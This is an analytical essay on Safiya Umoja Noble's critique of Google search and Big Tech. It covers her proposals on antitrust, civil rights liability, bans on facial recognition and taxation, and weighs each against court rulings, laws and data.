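# Safiya Umoja Noble on regulating Big Tech and governing AI by its present harms

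## What Noble found in search engines and what she proposed in 2018

Safiya Umoja Noble is an American scholar of information and society at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). She studies how search engines, and more recently AI, affect people who already face discrimination. She wants governments to base the rules for these systems on the harms people suffer now, such as discrimination, surveillance and poor working conditions, and on who must answer for them. This approach can conveniently be called harms-centered governance. Her proposals include civil rights law, company liability, bans on some technologies, fair treatment of workers, and taxes to pay for libraries, schools and universities. Most of them are based on a diagnosis she first set out at length in *Algorithms of Oppression*, her 2018 book about Google.

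Before she criticized advertising, Noble worked in multicultural marketing for about twelve years. She built brands for Black and Latino customers and spent as much time keeping clients from losing sales by looking racist. She has two degrees in sociology from California's state universities and a doctorate in library and information science from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. At UCLA she holds an endowed chair in the social sciences and directs the Center on Resilience and Digital Justice. She told the podcast My Robot Teacher in late 2025 that she founded the center in response to the George Floyd protests of 2020. The MacArthur Foundation made her a fellow in 2021.

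### The searches

In fall 2010 Noble searched Google for "black girls" while looking for things that might interest her stepdaughter and nieces. The first result was a pornographic site.

For her study, Noble combined the racial and ethnic categories of the US census with words for gender and searched for the combinations. In an interview, Social Science Space's *Safiya Noble on Search Engines* (2024), she said she ran "dozens and dozens of searches". Although she had not typed "sex" or "porn", Black, Latina and Asian girls appeared almost entirely as pornography or as sexual commodities. She later recalled that pornography filled about 80 percent of the first page for "black girls", while "white girls" returned dresses in the color white. In September 2011, a pornographic site was still the top result for "black girls".

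By August 2012, after Google had released an update to its ranking system called Panda, pornography no longer led the results for "black girls", though Latinas and Asian girls were still sexualized in search results. Noble had also written about the problem that year for *Bitch*, a feminist magazine. It's not clear which of these affected the results. In the book, she wrote that outsiders cannot know why a secret ranking formula changes, but in 2024 she credited critics, including herself, whose findings the companies act on.

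### From advertising to public harm

Noble starts from the premise that a business looks after its customers, and Google's customers are the companies that buy advertising, not the people who search. In *My Robot Teacher* she guessed that Google's staff make sure Procter & Gamble appears fairly in search results, while nobody runs the same check for girls of color.

Noble's accounts sometimes conflate two kinds of payment. Advertisers can pay Google to place ads, and site owners can pay specialists in search engine optimization to shape their pages so that a ranking formula favors them. Only optimization directly affects the unpaid results, which are the ones Noble recorded. She is right that pornography companies had the money and skill to rank highly for the search "black girls", and that Black girls had neither. It is harder to show that Google profited from those results, because money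 spent on optimization need not go to Google.

Noble cites Pew Research Center surveys finding that most people never look past the first page of results and more than 70 percent consider search engines trustworthy. This trust is understandable, since search engines do work well for simple requests such as finding nearby pizza. But people tend to type short, general queries, and the results of these are much easier to influence through optimization than the results of long, specific ones. In an essay published before the book came out, Noble (2017) objected that search results "feign impartiality and objectivity" while Google treats the ranking method as a trade secret.

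Commercial choices then harm the public because people act on what they believe they have learned. Noble's gravest example is Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black worshipers in a Charleston church in 2015. Roof wrote that he had searched Google for "black on White crime" and that what he found permanently changed him. His source was the Council of Conservative Citizens, a white supremacist group, rather than the FBI statistics, which show that most violence against white Americans comes from other white Americans. The account is Roof's own, and Noble describes his outlook as racist before he searched, so the case shows that a search engine reinforced his belief but probably didn't create it. Noble bases her broader claim, that stereotyped results make people less sympathetic to the group they depict, on research into mass media. Applying that research to search engines is reasonable, but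 it is an inference.

Noble coined the term *technological redlining* for digital systems that deepen racial inequality. It recalls redlining by American banks, which refused loans in Black neighborhoods or charged more for them. She also coined the broader term *algorithmic oppression* for the idea that racism and sexism are part of how automated systems sort information, not occasional faults in systems that otherwise work. Noble argued that the scandals companies tend to describe as glitches form a pattern. Her examples included a Google photo service that tagged Black people as apes and a Google Maps search on a racist slur that led to the Obama White House.

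### What she asked for in 2018

Noble's largest demand in the book is that government break up and regulate technology monopolies such as Google. She argued that their concentrated power and cultural influence leave almost no room for competitors, and that a monopoly over information endangers democracy. She also wanted the public to treat information as a public good, which advertising companies should not govern. She therefore proposed public interest search engines that librarians would curate without a profit motive.

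Her third remedy was for technology companies to hire people with graduate degrees in ethnic studies, gender studies, the social sciences and the humanities. She argued that they would recognize a racist result, ask different questions and test products differently. She repeated this in 2025, adding that many computer science students use high school exams to skip college humanities courses and then have no room in their schedules for electives, so they design products for a society they have hardly studied.

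These remedies don't fit together easily. Hiring better-informed employees could correct the failure if it came from ignorance, but Noble otherwise attributes it to incentives, and an employee who spots a problem still works for a company that sells advertising. Noble told the interviewers Dawson and McLeod in 2018 that it is "disingenuous" to expect such companies to behave like public-interest institutions. On that view, new staff could usefully catch particular insults before release, but they could not change the company's purpose.

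### How well the diagnosis holds

Noble chose to read a small number of searches closely, rather than measure rates, to bring out the social meaning of each case. This method is enough to prove that Google showed pornography to people searching for "Black girls". It can't establish how often searches go wrong, or whether they go wrong more often for Black women than for other groups across the full range of queries. Other researchers have made some comparisons between groups. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney of Harvard found that searches for traditionally Black names were far more likely to bring up ads for arrest records than searches for traditionally white names.

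Defenders of Google often say that its results only mirror the web and the people who use it. LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, told the technology news outlet The Markup (2020) that pornography companies had probably been more effective than people writing for young Black women at producing content that Google could link to "Black girls". Google's spokesperson agreed that stereotypes in the wider culture can end up in its products. Noble answers that many Black communities were already online and search engines failed to pick them up. She adds that a product modeled on the majority's habits will always leave out the minority, whatever its makers intended. Both sides think the stereotypes come from outside Google, but they disagree about whether a company that amplifies them is responsible.

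Google had fixed Noble's example by the time her book came out, and she acknowledged in it that searches for "black girls" returned much less pornography. But she argued that new cases kept appearing, and The Markup found one in July 2020. Its reporters typed "Black girls" into Keyword Planner, the Google tool that suggests search terms for advertisers to buy. Google's own filter flagged 203 of the 435 suggestions as adult, and many of the other 232 would also have led to pornography. Most of the suggestions for Latina and Asian girls, and for boys of the same groups, were pornographic as well. "White girls" and "White boys" produced no suggestions.

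The zero for white children counts against the mirror defense, since the web has plenty of pornography about white people. Google did not explain the zero. It said that its filters had failed, removed the terms, and appears to have blocked every combination of a race or ethnicity with "girls" or "boys" soon after the reporters called. It added that an ad using a suggested keyword would not necessarily have been approved. Ordinary users never saw the tool. Still, the association had survived for eight years in the advertising business, where Google earns its money, after the company had cleaned up its public search results. This is good evidence that Google was patching cases one at a time. Testing Noble's stronger claim, that oppression is fundamental to how the web operates, would require much wider measurement than she or The Markup attempted.

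### The break-up demand in court

Since 2018, a federal court has largely agreed with Noble's premise that Google's power shuts out competitors. The Justice Department and eleven states sued in October 2020, and more states joined later. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with results. According to the Department of Justice, Google had handled about 90 percent of US searches for years. Google broke the law through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022 (Vaheesan, 2026, *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*). Google rejects the ruling, and its vice president Mulholland (2025) wrote in *Read our statement on today's decision in the case involving Google Search* that "competition is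 intense and people can easily choose the services they want."

The break-up did not follow. The government had asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser at once, and the Android operating system later if competition had not recovered within five years. In September 2025 he refused both requests. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) sets out his reasons:

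- Courts should order a sale only with great caution, and the government had not shown that milder remedies would fail.
- Lawful conduct, including the quality of Google's search engine, had played an important part in keeping its monopoly.
- The illegal contracts had not closed off Chrome to rivals, and most Chrome users live outside the United States.
- A sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky".

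Mehta instead banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Google may still pay to be the default, but only under contracts of a year or less.

Both sides appealed in early 2026. Google wants the monopoly finding reversed. The government's cross-appeal, in the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) of October 21, challenges only the refusal to ban default payments, so the sale of Chrome is no longer in dispute. The parties asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. In a separate case over Google's advertising tools, Judge Leonie Brinkema likewise found illegal monopolies but declined, in September 2026, to order a sale. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that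 all three federal attempts to break up a major technology company have failed, with trials of Amazon and Apple still ahead.

Noble's reasons for a break-up had little bearing on the court's remedies. The court tied these to particular contracts and their effect on rivals, not to cultural influence or harm to democracy. Even a sale of Chrome would have left Google's search engine and search advertising inside one company, the combination she objects to. Congress could go further than the court. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, introduced in the 2021-22 Congress, would have barred certain large platforms from owning businesses that create a conflict of interest, but it never became law.

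More advertising-funded search engines probably wouldn't cure the harm Noble describes, because they would compete for the same advertisers and the same majority audience. At first they might even show the same results. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) lets qualified competitors license Google's ranked results for up to 40 percent of their US queries in the first year, a share that then shrinks over five years as they build their own systems. Still, users who disliked Google's results in 2010 had few places to go, and a rival might have won customers by serving Black women better. In her marketing years, Noble herself thought that respect for customers of color was also a market opportunity.

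Vaheesan, who works at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, thinks competition can make companies worse. Google at first sold ads that matched the words of a search, and began selling ads based on tracking people only after it went public in 2004. But the pressure to change came from investors who wanted new revenue, and only partly from rivals, so the example is stronger evidence against advertising as a business than against competition.

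Noble took a similar position in 2024, when she called for more search engines with distinct purposes, so that people could shop on one and look for trustworthy knowledge on another that carries no advertising. A break-up might make room for such engines, but somebody would still have to build and pay for them. Her study can't show how much of the harm comes from advertising, because she concentrated on Google as the largest engine. Running the same queries on several engines, with and without ads, would be a fairer test.

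### Biased toward what?

Noble has since said in *My Robot Teacher* that if she could rewrite parts of the book, she would be "much more explicit" that "we cannot de-bias technology", and that trying is probably not worthwhile. People make these systems, and their judgments depend on context and differ between countries, so there is no neutral state to return to. She prefers to ask "what are we biased toward?" A designer can tilt a system toward civil rights or let old values persist unnoticed. Her example is the stereotype of Black women as hypersexual. She traces it to the period after the transatlantic slave trade became illegal, when slaveholders depended on enslaved women having children and the stereotype helped to excuse this. A search engine that ranks pornography first for "black girls" perpetuates the stereotype even if none of its engineers know that history.

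The revision gives Noble a better answer to the mirror defense, because a system that reproduces the web as it stands is also biased toward whoever already dominates it. Under it, Google's removal of pornography from those results was also a bias, though one she would approve of. She has not settled who should choose the direction of the bias when people disagree about it. Her hiring remedy would bring in employees who know the history, but their employers would still make the final decision.

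## Civil rights law, company liability and bans

A technology company keeps the final say over its own products, so the people it harms need some outside power over the company. Noble has looked for that power in the law. At first she complained that no law applied. Later she called for specific rights and agencies, and for governments to take some technologies off the market.

Noble told DeVega (2018), in *How algorithms reproduce social and racial inequality*, "If an algorithm discriminates against you, you can't take it to court." She added that judges lack the data literacy to decide such cases and that no international body hears appeals when AI violates human rights. She is right that nobody can sue a piece of software, but people can sue the employer or bank that uses it, and sometimes they win. She is also right about the international gap. In a 2020 United Nations report, a special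 rapporteur wrote that states must prevent and remedy racial discrimination caused by digital technologies, but the report does not give injured people a place to file a claim.

Noble made a more drastic demand in 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. She wrote in *The Loss Of Public Goods To Big Tech* that defunding the police should also mean "dismantling and outlawing" the government and police technologies that worsen racial and economic injustice. That November she told Asher-Schapiro (2020), in *'Algorithms of oppression'*, that predictive policing and facial recognition particularly worried her because their users aim them at the people least able to resist.

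In 2021 Noble turned to more conventional legal measures. At a Carnegie Council panel, she said that people need to be able to sue for damages, and she expected state attorneys general to lead. In WNYC Studios' *The Hidden Biases of Search Engine Algorithms*, she proposed a digital office inside the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and a larger role for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. She also wanted victims to have recourse beyond civil claims. Her model was the campaign against sharing intimate images without consent, which had led to laws in most states.

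### Liability, repair and fines

Noble put these demands together in Bloomberg's *Whistleblowers Warn About the Dark Side of AI* (2023). She gave the example of a person who can't get a job because Google's search results spread false information about them. They can fill in a form asking Google to remove it, but their request joins hundreds of thousands of others. She wanted intermediaries to whom people could report a faulty product, liability for the company, and a right to sue or obtain some other repair. She also called for new civil rights laws and better-educated judges.

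Congress has since tried something similar for one kind of harm. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent. The FTC enforces this requirement, so victims still can't sue under the act if a platform ignores their request.

Noble also compared the fines that technology companies pay to "pocket lint" and said few people would want to run these companies if chief executives were personally liable. The fines have become harder to dismiss. Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion to settle claims by 47 states and other jurisdictions that it knowingly designed addictive products that harm children. Meta's 2024 profit was about $62 billion. But even a large fine may change little.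 When news broke in 2019 that the FTC would fine Facebook about $5 billion, nearly a quarter of its profit the previous year, the company's share price rose, presumably because investors had feared worse.

Lawsuits by individuals have also gone further than Noble could have expected in 2023. Juries in two states, California and New Mexico, decided against Meta and YouTube in March 2026 over harm to users that included addiction and depression. Parthasarathy, in *"Sacrifice subjects" and a proposal for people-first technology regulation*, calls the courts "at best, a partial solution", and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute objects that fines and litigation come after the harm. Noble would probably agree with both, since she wants regulation as well as lawsuits. But the verdicts show that jurors can judge a technology company's conduct without being experts in its software.

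### How the law reaches an automated decision

Disparate impact is the part of American law that best fits Noble's account of technology. Under this test, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it hurts a protected group more than others and is not justified, even without proof of intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court adopted the test in 1971, in a case about a power company that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that didn't need them. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991.

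Noble's favorite example shows why intent is the wrong thing to look for. In *The Questions For AI*, an interview with Wakelee-Lynch, she granted that Wall Street may not have been looking specifically for African Americans before the 2008 mortgage crisis. Its analysts were modeling consumers, but decades of redlining and segregated housing had shaped the data, so models that identified people for subprime loans picked out Black borrowers anyway.

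The calculation is simpler for hiring. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants apply to a company, and its screening tool passes 60 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black applicants. Dividing the lower pass rate by the higher gives 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. Under a guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) is evidence of adverse impact. The tool would need to pass 48 Black applicants to reach that threshold.

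That ratio doesn't decide the case, because courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. With 100 applicants in each group, it probably couldn't, because the gap is about 2.8 standard deviations and courts often treat anything above two as significant. If the company had only ten applicants from each group and passed six and four, the ratio would be the same, but chance could easily explain the gap. A large company can meet the guideline even when its gap is very unlikely to be luck. For example, it could pass 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 500 of 1,000 Black ones, a ratio of 0.83.

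The employer may argue that the tool measures something the job requires. A typing test for typists would easily meet that standard, while a tool that selects people who resemble past employees would be harder to defend. Even if the employer succeeds, the applicants can win by identifying a less discriminatory method that meets the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt. These arguments require evidence about how the tool works, which rejected applicants rarely have. Courts can order back pay and make the employer change the practice, but federal employment law reserves compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination. So even when the law recognizes the harm Noble describes, it provides only part of the repair she wants.

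### Suing the company that makes the tool

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether applicants can also hold the software company liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected each time. He sued Workday in 2023. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the screening to its software, as Mobley alleged. In May 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants nationwide aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

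Neither ruling found that the software discriminates. But if the agent theory holds, one lawsuit against a supplier could replace many against employers, each of which saw only its own applicants.

Private lawsuits like this one have become more important because the federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop prioritizing them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates workplace discrimination, then moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints, and in December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in federally funded programs. Workers can still sue because an executive order can't repeal the 1991 statute, but they have to do so without the commission's investigators.

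That repeal counts against Noble's proposal for a digital office in the Civil Rights Division, which would now answer to the department that repealed those rules. It supports her proposal for a private right of action, which lets people sue without waiting for an agency, because that right lasts through changes of government. State law also offers some protection against such changes. In *Our Tech, Our Future*, a collection from the Center for Civil Rights and Technology by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues (2026), Damon Hewitt calls state law "critical" to holding technology companies accountable.

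### Why a search result is different

None of this would help a girl who searches for people like herself and finds pornography. Civil rights statutes mostly cover decisions about things like jobs, loans, homes and schooling, and a degrading search result doesn't deny her any of these.

Noble would also have to overcome Section 230, the 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else posts. She objects, in IoAI's *Expert View*, that platforms rank and make money from this content, so "they are all in the media publishing business." At the Carnegie Council she added that companies want to avoid being publishers because the Federal Communications Commission would then regulate them. She is mistaken, because the commission regulates broadcasters but has no general power over publishers, and Section 230 also protects services that moderate what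 they carry. Her stronger point is that the companies do the ranking themselves.

Some courts have accepted versions of that point. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that Roommates.com could not claim immunity for questions it required users to answer about their sex, sexual orientation and children. Sylvain (2021), in *Platform Realism, Informational Inequality, and Section 230 Reform*, cites the case and finds that courts have become more attentive to what platforms themselves do. In 2024 another appeals court held that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous video to a ten-year-old was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover. But the judges based that reasoning on a Supreme Court opinion that treats curating a feed as expression protected by the First Amendment, so a company that loses Section 230 immunity this way may gain a First Amendment defense.

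Repealing Section 230 would therefore not be enough. The girl would still need a legal wrong to sue over, and defamation law doesn't protect a group as large as Black girls.

Two new laws would do most of what legislation can to close the gap. The first would cover automated decisions about work, housing, credit and similar matters. It would require independent tests for bias and let people who are harmed sue both the company that uses a tool and the company that makes it. The proposed AI Civil Rights Act comes close to this. In *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI*, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Hendrix (2026) that the center had worked hard on the bill and that any federal standard should leave states free to pass their own laws. Turner Lee makes a similar case for new civil rights rules in *It's Time for an Updated Big Tech Civil Rights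 Regime*.

The other law would cover Noble's jobseeker. It would set a deadline for the search company to respond to a complaint, and give the jobseeker an independent appeal and a right to sue if the company ignores the complaint. Americans already have some rights of this kind when a background-check company gets their record wrong. Neither law would cover the search results for "black girls", because those results aren't about a particular person. An order to rank the results more respectfully would probably be unconstitutional, so Noble's public search engines look more promising than a lawsuit for addressing that harm.

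### The case against, and what happened in Colorado

Employers have a serious complaint about disparate impact. A company that discovers the 0.67 ratio can't raise Black applicants' scores, because the 1991 law also forbids adjusting test scores by race. It can't safely discard the results either. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after no Black candidate scored high enough for the open posts. A cautious employer may drop the tool and go back to human interviewers, whose prejudices are harder to measure. Testing also costs money, and a small business that rents its software may be unable to inspect it.

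Opponents also say that a bias test imposes an ideology, because someone has to choose what counts as fair. Fairness could mean equal pass rates or equally accurate predictions of job performance, and a tool often can't deliver both when groups differ in the qualifications it measures. Noble's own view that nobody can de-bias technology supports this objection. If every system is biased in some direction, a mandatory test biases it in the direction the state prefers. She can reply that legislatures make such choices all the time. Congress made one in the 1991 act, which still lets employers defend a practice that the job requires.

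In the Clayman Institute's *Gender, Power, and AI*, a panel on which Noble spoke, the moderator, Genevieve Smith, described Colorado's attempt to settle these questions by statute. By her account, the state's 2024 AI law would have required companies that used AI in decisions about matters such as hiring, housing and health care to guard against discrimination and assess their systems for it. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, claiming that the law would force its chatbot Grok to promote the state's ideological views. Smith objected that the law did not address speech at all. The Justice Department joined the suit, and the legislature then weakened the law substantially in 2026.

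She is mostly right. The Colorado law's duties applied to consequential decisions, and a chatbot makes none in ordinary conversation. But the original text exempted chatbots only if their makers had a policy against generating discriminatory content, which gave xAI's complaint some basis. A narrower law about hiring and lending tools would have been easier to defend. Even in its original form, the law left enforcement to the state attorney general and gave injured people no new right to sue, the remedy Noble has asked for most often.

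Another argument is that companies correct themselves. Cathy Edwards, a Google vice president, told Asher-Schapiro in 2020 that the company had a full team working on "scalable solutions" to stereotypes in its results. Noble says that Google treats each criticism "like a ticket", fixing it but leaving the underlying logic alone. After a teenager, Kabir Alli, showed that a search for Black teenagers brought up criminal photos, Google tried to fix the results, but a search for "four Black teenagers" still produced such photos, according to a later news story.

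She has better evidence from Europe. In Germany and France, where Nazi material is illegal, Google and Facebook spend heavily on finding and removing it to avoid large fines. This suggests that they could do more in the United States if the law required it. But a banned symbol is easier to recognize than a stereotype, and many Americans would not want their government to have the same power over speech.

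### Bans and accurate surveillance

In the 2023 Bloomberg conversation, Noble went beyond regulation and said that many types of AI "should be abolished" because their makers' claims are unfounded and the products have proved harmful. She was not convinced that AI can be used for good. She also dismissed software to predict the next mass shooter as snake oil, and the rarity of such crimes supports her criticism. If ten of 250 million adults will commit one, a tool that classifies 99 percent of people correctly would still flag about 2.5 million harmless people.

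Facial recognition is a harder case because it has improved so much. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software for guessing gender from photos misclassified up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the American Civil Liberties Union ran photos of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition the same year, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to people police had arrested. Amazon objected that the ACLU had set the threshold for a match too low. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's testing agency, found that many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, though some of the most accurate showed no detectable gap when searching a database. By 2025 the best systems in its tests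 found the right person more than 99 percent of the time, given good photographs.

Police often run facial recognition on poor photos. In January 2020, Detroit officers wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched his old driver's license photo to a blurry still from a store camera. They held him for about 30 hours. By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight such arrests. Better software would prevent some of them, but a search can return the most similar faces in a database even when the culprit isn't in it. A witness who is then shown one of those photos may well identify the wrong person, because the software picked the photo for its resemblance to the culprit.

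Fortune (2020) reported that in June 2020 IBM stopped selling facial recognition to police indefinitely, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped temporarily. This did not solve the problem, because the software in the Williams case came from other suppliers, which could go on selling. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. That rule addresses the known failure more directly than greater accuracy would, and it still lets police use the software to look for leads.

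Noble's objection to faulty systems gets weaker as they improve. Her standard for abolishing a technology may stop applying too, since it depends partly on the claims made for the technology being unfounded, and the claim that facial recognition can identify people is now well founded. Other objections in her 2020 essay still apply to accurate systems. She wrote that governments after September 11, 2001 used surveillance more invasively on people with brown skin, and accurate cameras in the same neighborhoods would repeat that. She also feared the loss of free movement, which accuracy makes worse because a system that rarely errs can follow everyone. Her fellow panelist at the Carnegie Council, Meredith Broussard, made the clearest argument for giving up an accurate system. Drawing on Buolamwini's work, Broussard said that police disproportionately use facial recognition against poor communities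 and communities of color, so nobody should use it, however accurate it is.

That argument is more convincing for some uses than for others. Searching for one robbery suspect, with independent evidence before any arrest, is very different from scanning every face at a protest. The George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, which never became law, would have banned facial recognition on video from police body cameras and patrol cars. IBM's chief executive supported the bill and also called for bias testing and audits, according to the Wilson Center's *Why Banning Facial Recognition is Not Enough*. Montoya-Boyer's coalition now wants to prohibit domestic mass surveillance, and Noble's remaining objections are strongest against that use.

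## Labor, taxes and public institutions

Lawsuits and bans can stop a company from doing harm, but they don't fund the libraries, schools and search services that Noble would like people to use instead. She thinks technology companies should pay for them because the companies take more from the public than they give back.

In her 2020 essay, Noble wrote that Big Tech uses federal grants and tax subsidies for expensive research, hires people educated in public schools, and depends on public roads, airports and post offices. It then avoids the taxes that maintain all this. It also relies on contractors and gig workers, so fewer people get health insurance through an employer. Newsrooms, libraries, schools and universities lose funding, and the public turns to the same companies for information. The companies' owners give away a tiny fraction of their wealth to causes they choose. Noble called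 these gifts "private drops into the desperately under-funded public pool" and objected that they replace taxes that ordinary workers have to pay.

She is right about the research. A National Science Foundation program on digital libraries helped fund the Stanford work that became Google. But taxes have little to do with what happened to newsrooms. American newspapers relied largely on advertising, and their advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2006 to less than $10 billion in 2020 as advertisers moved online. Newspapers would have lost those advertisers even if Google and Facebook had paid all their taxes.

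California provides a good example of her complaint about gifts replacing taxes. In 2024 a state senator proposed a levy on the largest platforms to fund tax credits for newsrooms that employ journalists. Legislators shelved it that August, after Google and the state agreed on a package of nearly $250 million over five years for journalism and an AI program. The state later cut its own first payment from $30 million to $10 million.

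### What the public got in return

Noble applied the argument to her home state in late 2025, on the podcast My Robot Teacher. She said that the richest industry on Earth had mostly not paid taxes, had moved most of its profits offshore and had drawn on California's public institutions. "What did we get in return?" she asked. In Los Angeles she saw caterers and restaurants closing as technology companies took over Hollywood, and she saw no sign that teachers were earning more or universities were hiring more professors.

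The claim about taxes is too strong. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Netflix paid $540.4 billion in income tax worldwide from 2016 to 2025, according to *The Silicon Six and their widening $300bn global tax gap* (2026) by the Fair Tax Foundation, one of the companies' harshest critics. Employees of these companies also pay California a great deal of income tax.

Noble described California State University, where she studied, as one of OpenAI's latest acquisitions, though the university is a customer. In February 2025 it announced a contract, reportedly worth about $17 million over 18 months, to provide ChatGPT to more than 460,000 students and 63,000 employees. That is about $32 a person for the full term, less than an individual subscriber pays for two months. The price is too low to be a large transfer of public wealth, but OpenAI has good reason to charge little for access to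 half a million potential long-term users. The podcast's co-host Sarah Senk, who teaches at the university, said that most of the faculty opposed the partnership.

The other host, the mathematician Taiyo Inoue, asked Noble about the benefits of AI, citing AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold has predicted about 200 million structures, and its makers shared a Nobel Prize. Noble conceded that AI might have some good applications, but asked how they would lead to healthcare for everyone after so much federal investment. She compared such projects to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists, she said, did incredible work and took no responsibility for what it meant for the public.

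AlphaFold supports part of her argument, because DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, an archive of structures that scientists had determined over five decades, largely with public money. But DeepMind put the predictions online for anyone to use free, which is a substantial return to the public. In 2024 it was more restrictive with AlphaFold 3, limiting the trained model to non-commercial research. No research tool could pass Noble's test, because whether a patient can afford a drug depends on prices and insurance. Her question is better directed at the governments that fund the research, since they could make affordable prices or a share of the income a condition of funding.

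### The $155.3 billion

Noble wrote in her essay that the same six companies had avoided $155.3 billion in taxes between 2010 and 2019. The figure comes from *Tax gap of Silicon Six over $100 billion so far this decade*, a December 2019 summary by Fair Tax Mark, a British non-profit that certifies companies for responsible tax conduct and is now called the Fair Tax Foundation.

The group calculates the tax gap by multiplying a company's profit by the headline tax rate and subtracting the income tax the company paid in cash. If a company makes $100 million where the rate is 25 percent and pays $17 million, the gap is $8 million. The calculation does not distinguish between the causes of the gap. In this example, $3 million might come from a credit that Congress created to encourage research, $2 million from tax that the company will pay in a later year, and $3 million from booking profits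 in Bermuda.

Delayed tax can make a single year look especially bad. If a company buys $50 million of servers and deducts the cost evenly over five years, at a 21 percent rate it saves $2.1 million a year. If the law lets it deduct the full cost at once, it saves $10.5 million in the first year. The total is the same, but the first year's tax bill is $8.4 million lower. These differences tend to cancel out over a decade, but a company that buys more servers every year can keep putting off the bill.

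Fair Tax Mark also compared the cash the companies paid with the current tax they had reported to investors. The group considered that gap, $100.2 billion, more significant, but Noble used the larger number. Reported tax and cash payments can differ widely for a single company. Google said in 2019 that its global tax rate had been over 23 percent for ten years, while Fair Tax Mark put its cash payments at 15.8 percent of profit. Both could be true, because a company can report tax that it hasn't yet paid.

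The group repeated the exercise in the Fair Tax Foundation's *Silicon Six end the decade with 100 billion tax shortfall* (2021) and has done so twice more since.

| Published | Years covered | Tax gap | Rate used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2010–2019 | $155.3 billion | US rate given in company filings |
| 2021 | 2011–2020 | $149.4 billion | US rate, with 13.1% for foreign profits from 2018 |
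| 2025 | 2015–2024 | $277.8 billion | National and local rates combined |
| 2026 | 2016–2025 | $316.7 billion | Rates where the customers are |

The gap has doubled since Noble wrote, but this may not mean that tax avoidance has doubled, since profits also grew enormously and the group changed how it calculates the gap. The six companies paid about the same share of their profits in cash taxes in the decade to 2020 (16.1 percent) as in the decade to 2025 (16.5 percent). In 2025 alone, the share was lower, at 12.3 percent, largely because of new American tax reliefs.

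Noble called all this "tax evasion", which is the wrong term. Evasion is a crime, such as hiding income from the authorities. Avoidance means using the law to pay less, and Sherman (2019) described the strategies behind the $155.3 billion as legal in *A New Report Claims Big Tech Companies Used Legal Loopholes*. The Fair Tax Foundation concedes in *The Silicon Six and their enduring global tax gap* (2025) that comparing cash payments with headline rates is "extremely crude" and does not account for legitimate tax breaks. TechSpot reported that Amazon, Meta and Netflix responded to that edition by saying they comply with the law.

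Some of the gap is in dispute. The six companies have claimed $83.4 billion in tax benefits that they think may be disallowed in an audit, and the US tax agency wants $15.9 billion from Meta over intellectual property transferred to Ireland. Losing that dispute would not make Meta guilty of evasion, which requires intent to break the law. Noble could stop calling it evasion and keep her argument, because legal tax avoidance also leaves less public money for institutions such as libraries.

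### Who would pay, and who would get the money

Noble wrote that the technology sector's unpaid taxes "would go a long way" toward closing the country's healthcare and racial wealth gaps. Her figure works out to about $15.5 billion a year, which would have covered roughly 0.4 percent of the approximately $3.8 trillion Americans spent on health in 2019. But the same amount could double the budgets of all the public libraries in the United States, which run on roughly $14 billion a year.

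But Fair Tax Mark concluded that most of the tax shortfall almost certainly arose outside the United States, so collecting it would mainly have helped other countries' treasuries. Libraries depend mostly on local governments, so Congress would have had to direct any federal share to them, and it might have preferred to spend the money on defense or on cutting other taxes. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the federal agency that supports libraries reduced to the minimum the law allows.

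A legislature can settle this in advance by dedicating the revenue. Maryland did so in 2021, when it became the first state to tax digital advertising and assigned the proceeds to a fund for its public schools. Technology companies have fought the tax in court since. Maryland's tax is the closest American model for what Noble wants, and she could reasonably ask for a version that pays for libraries.

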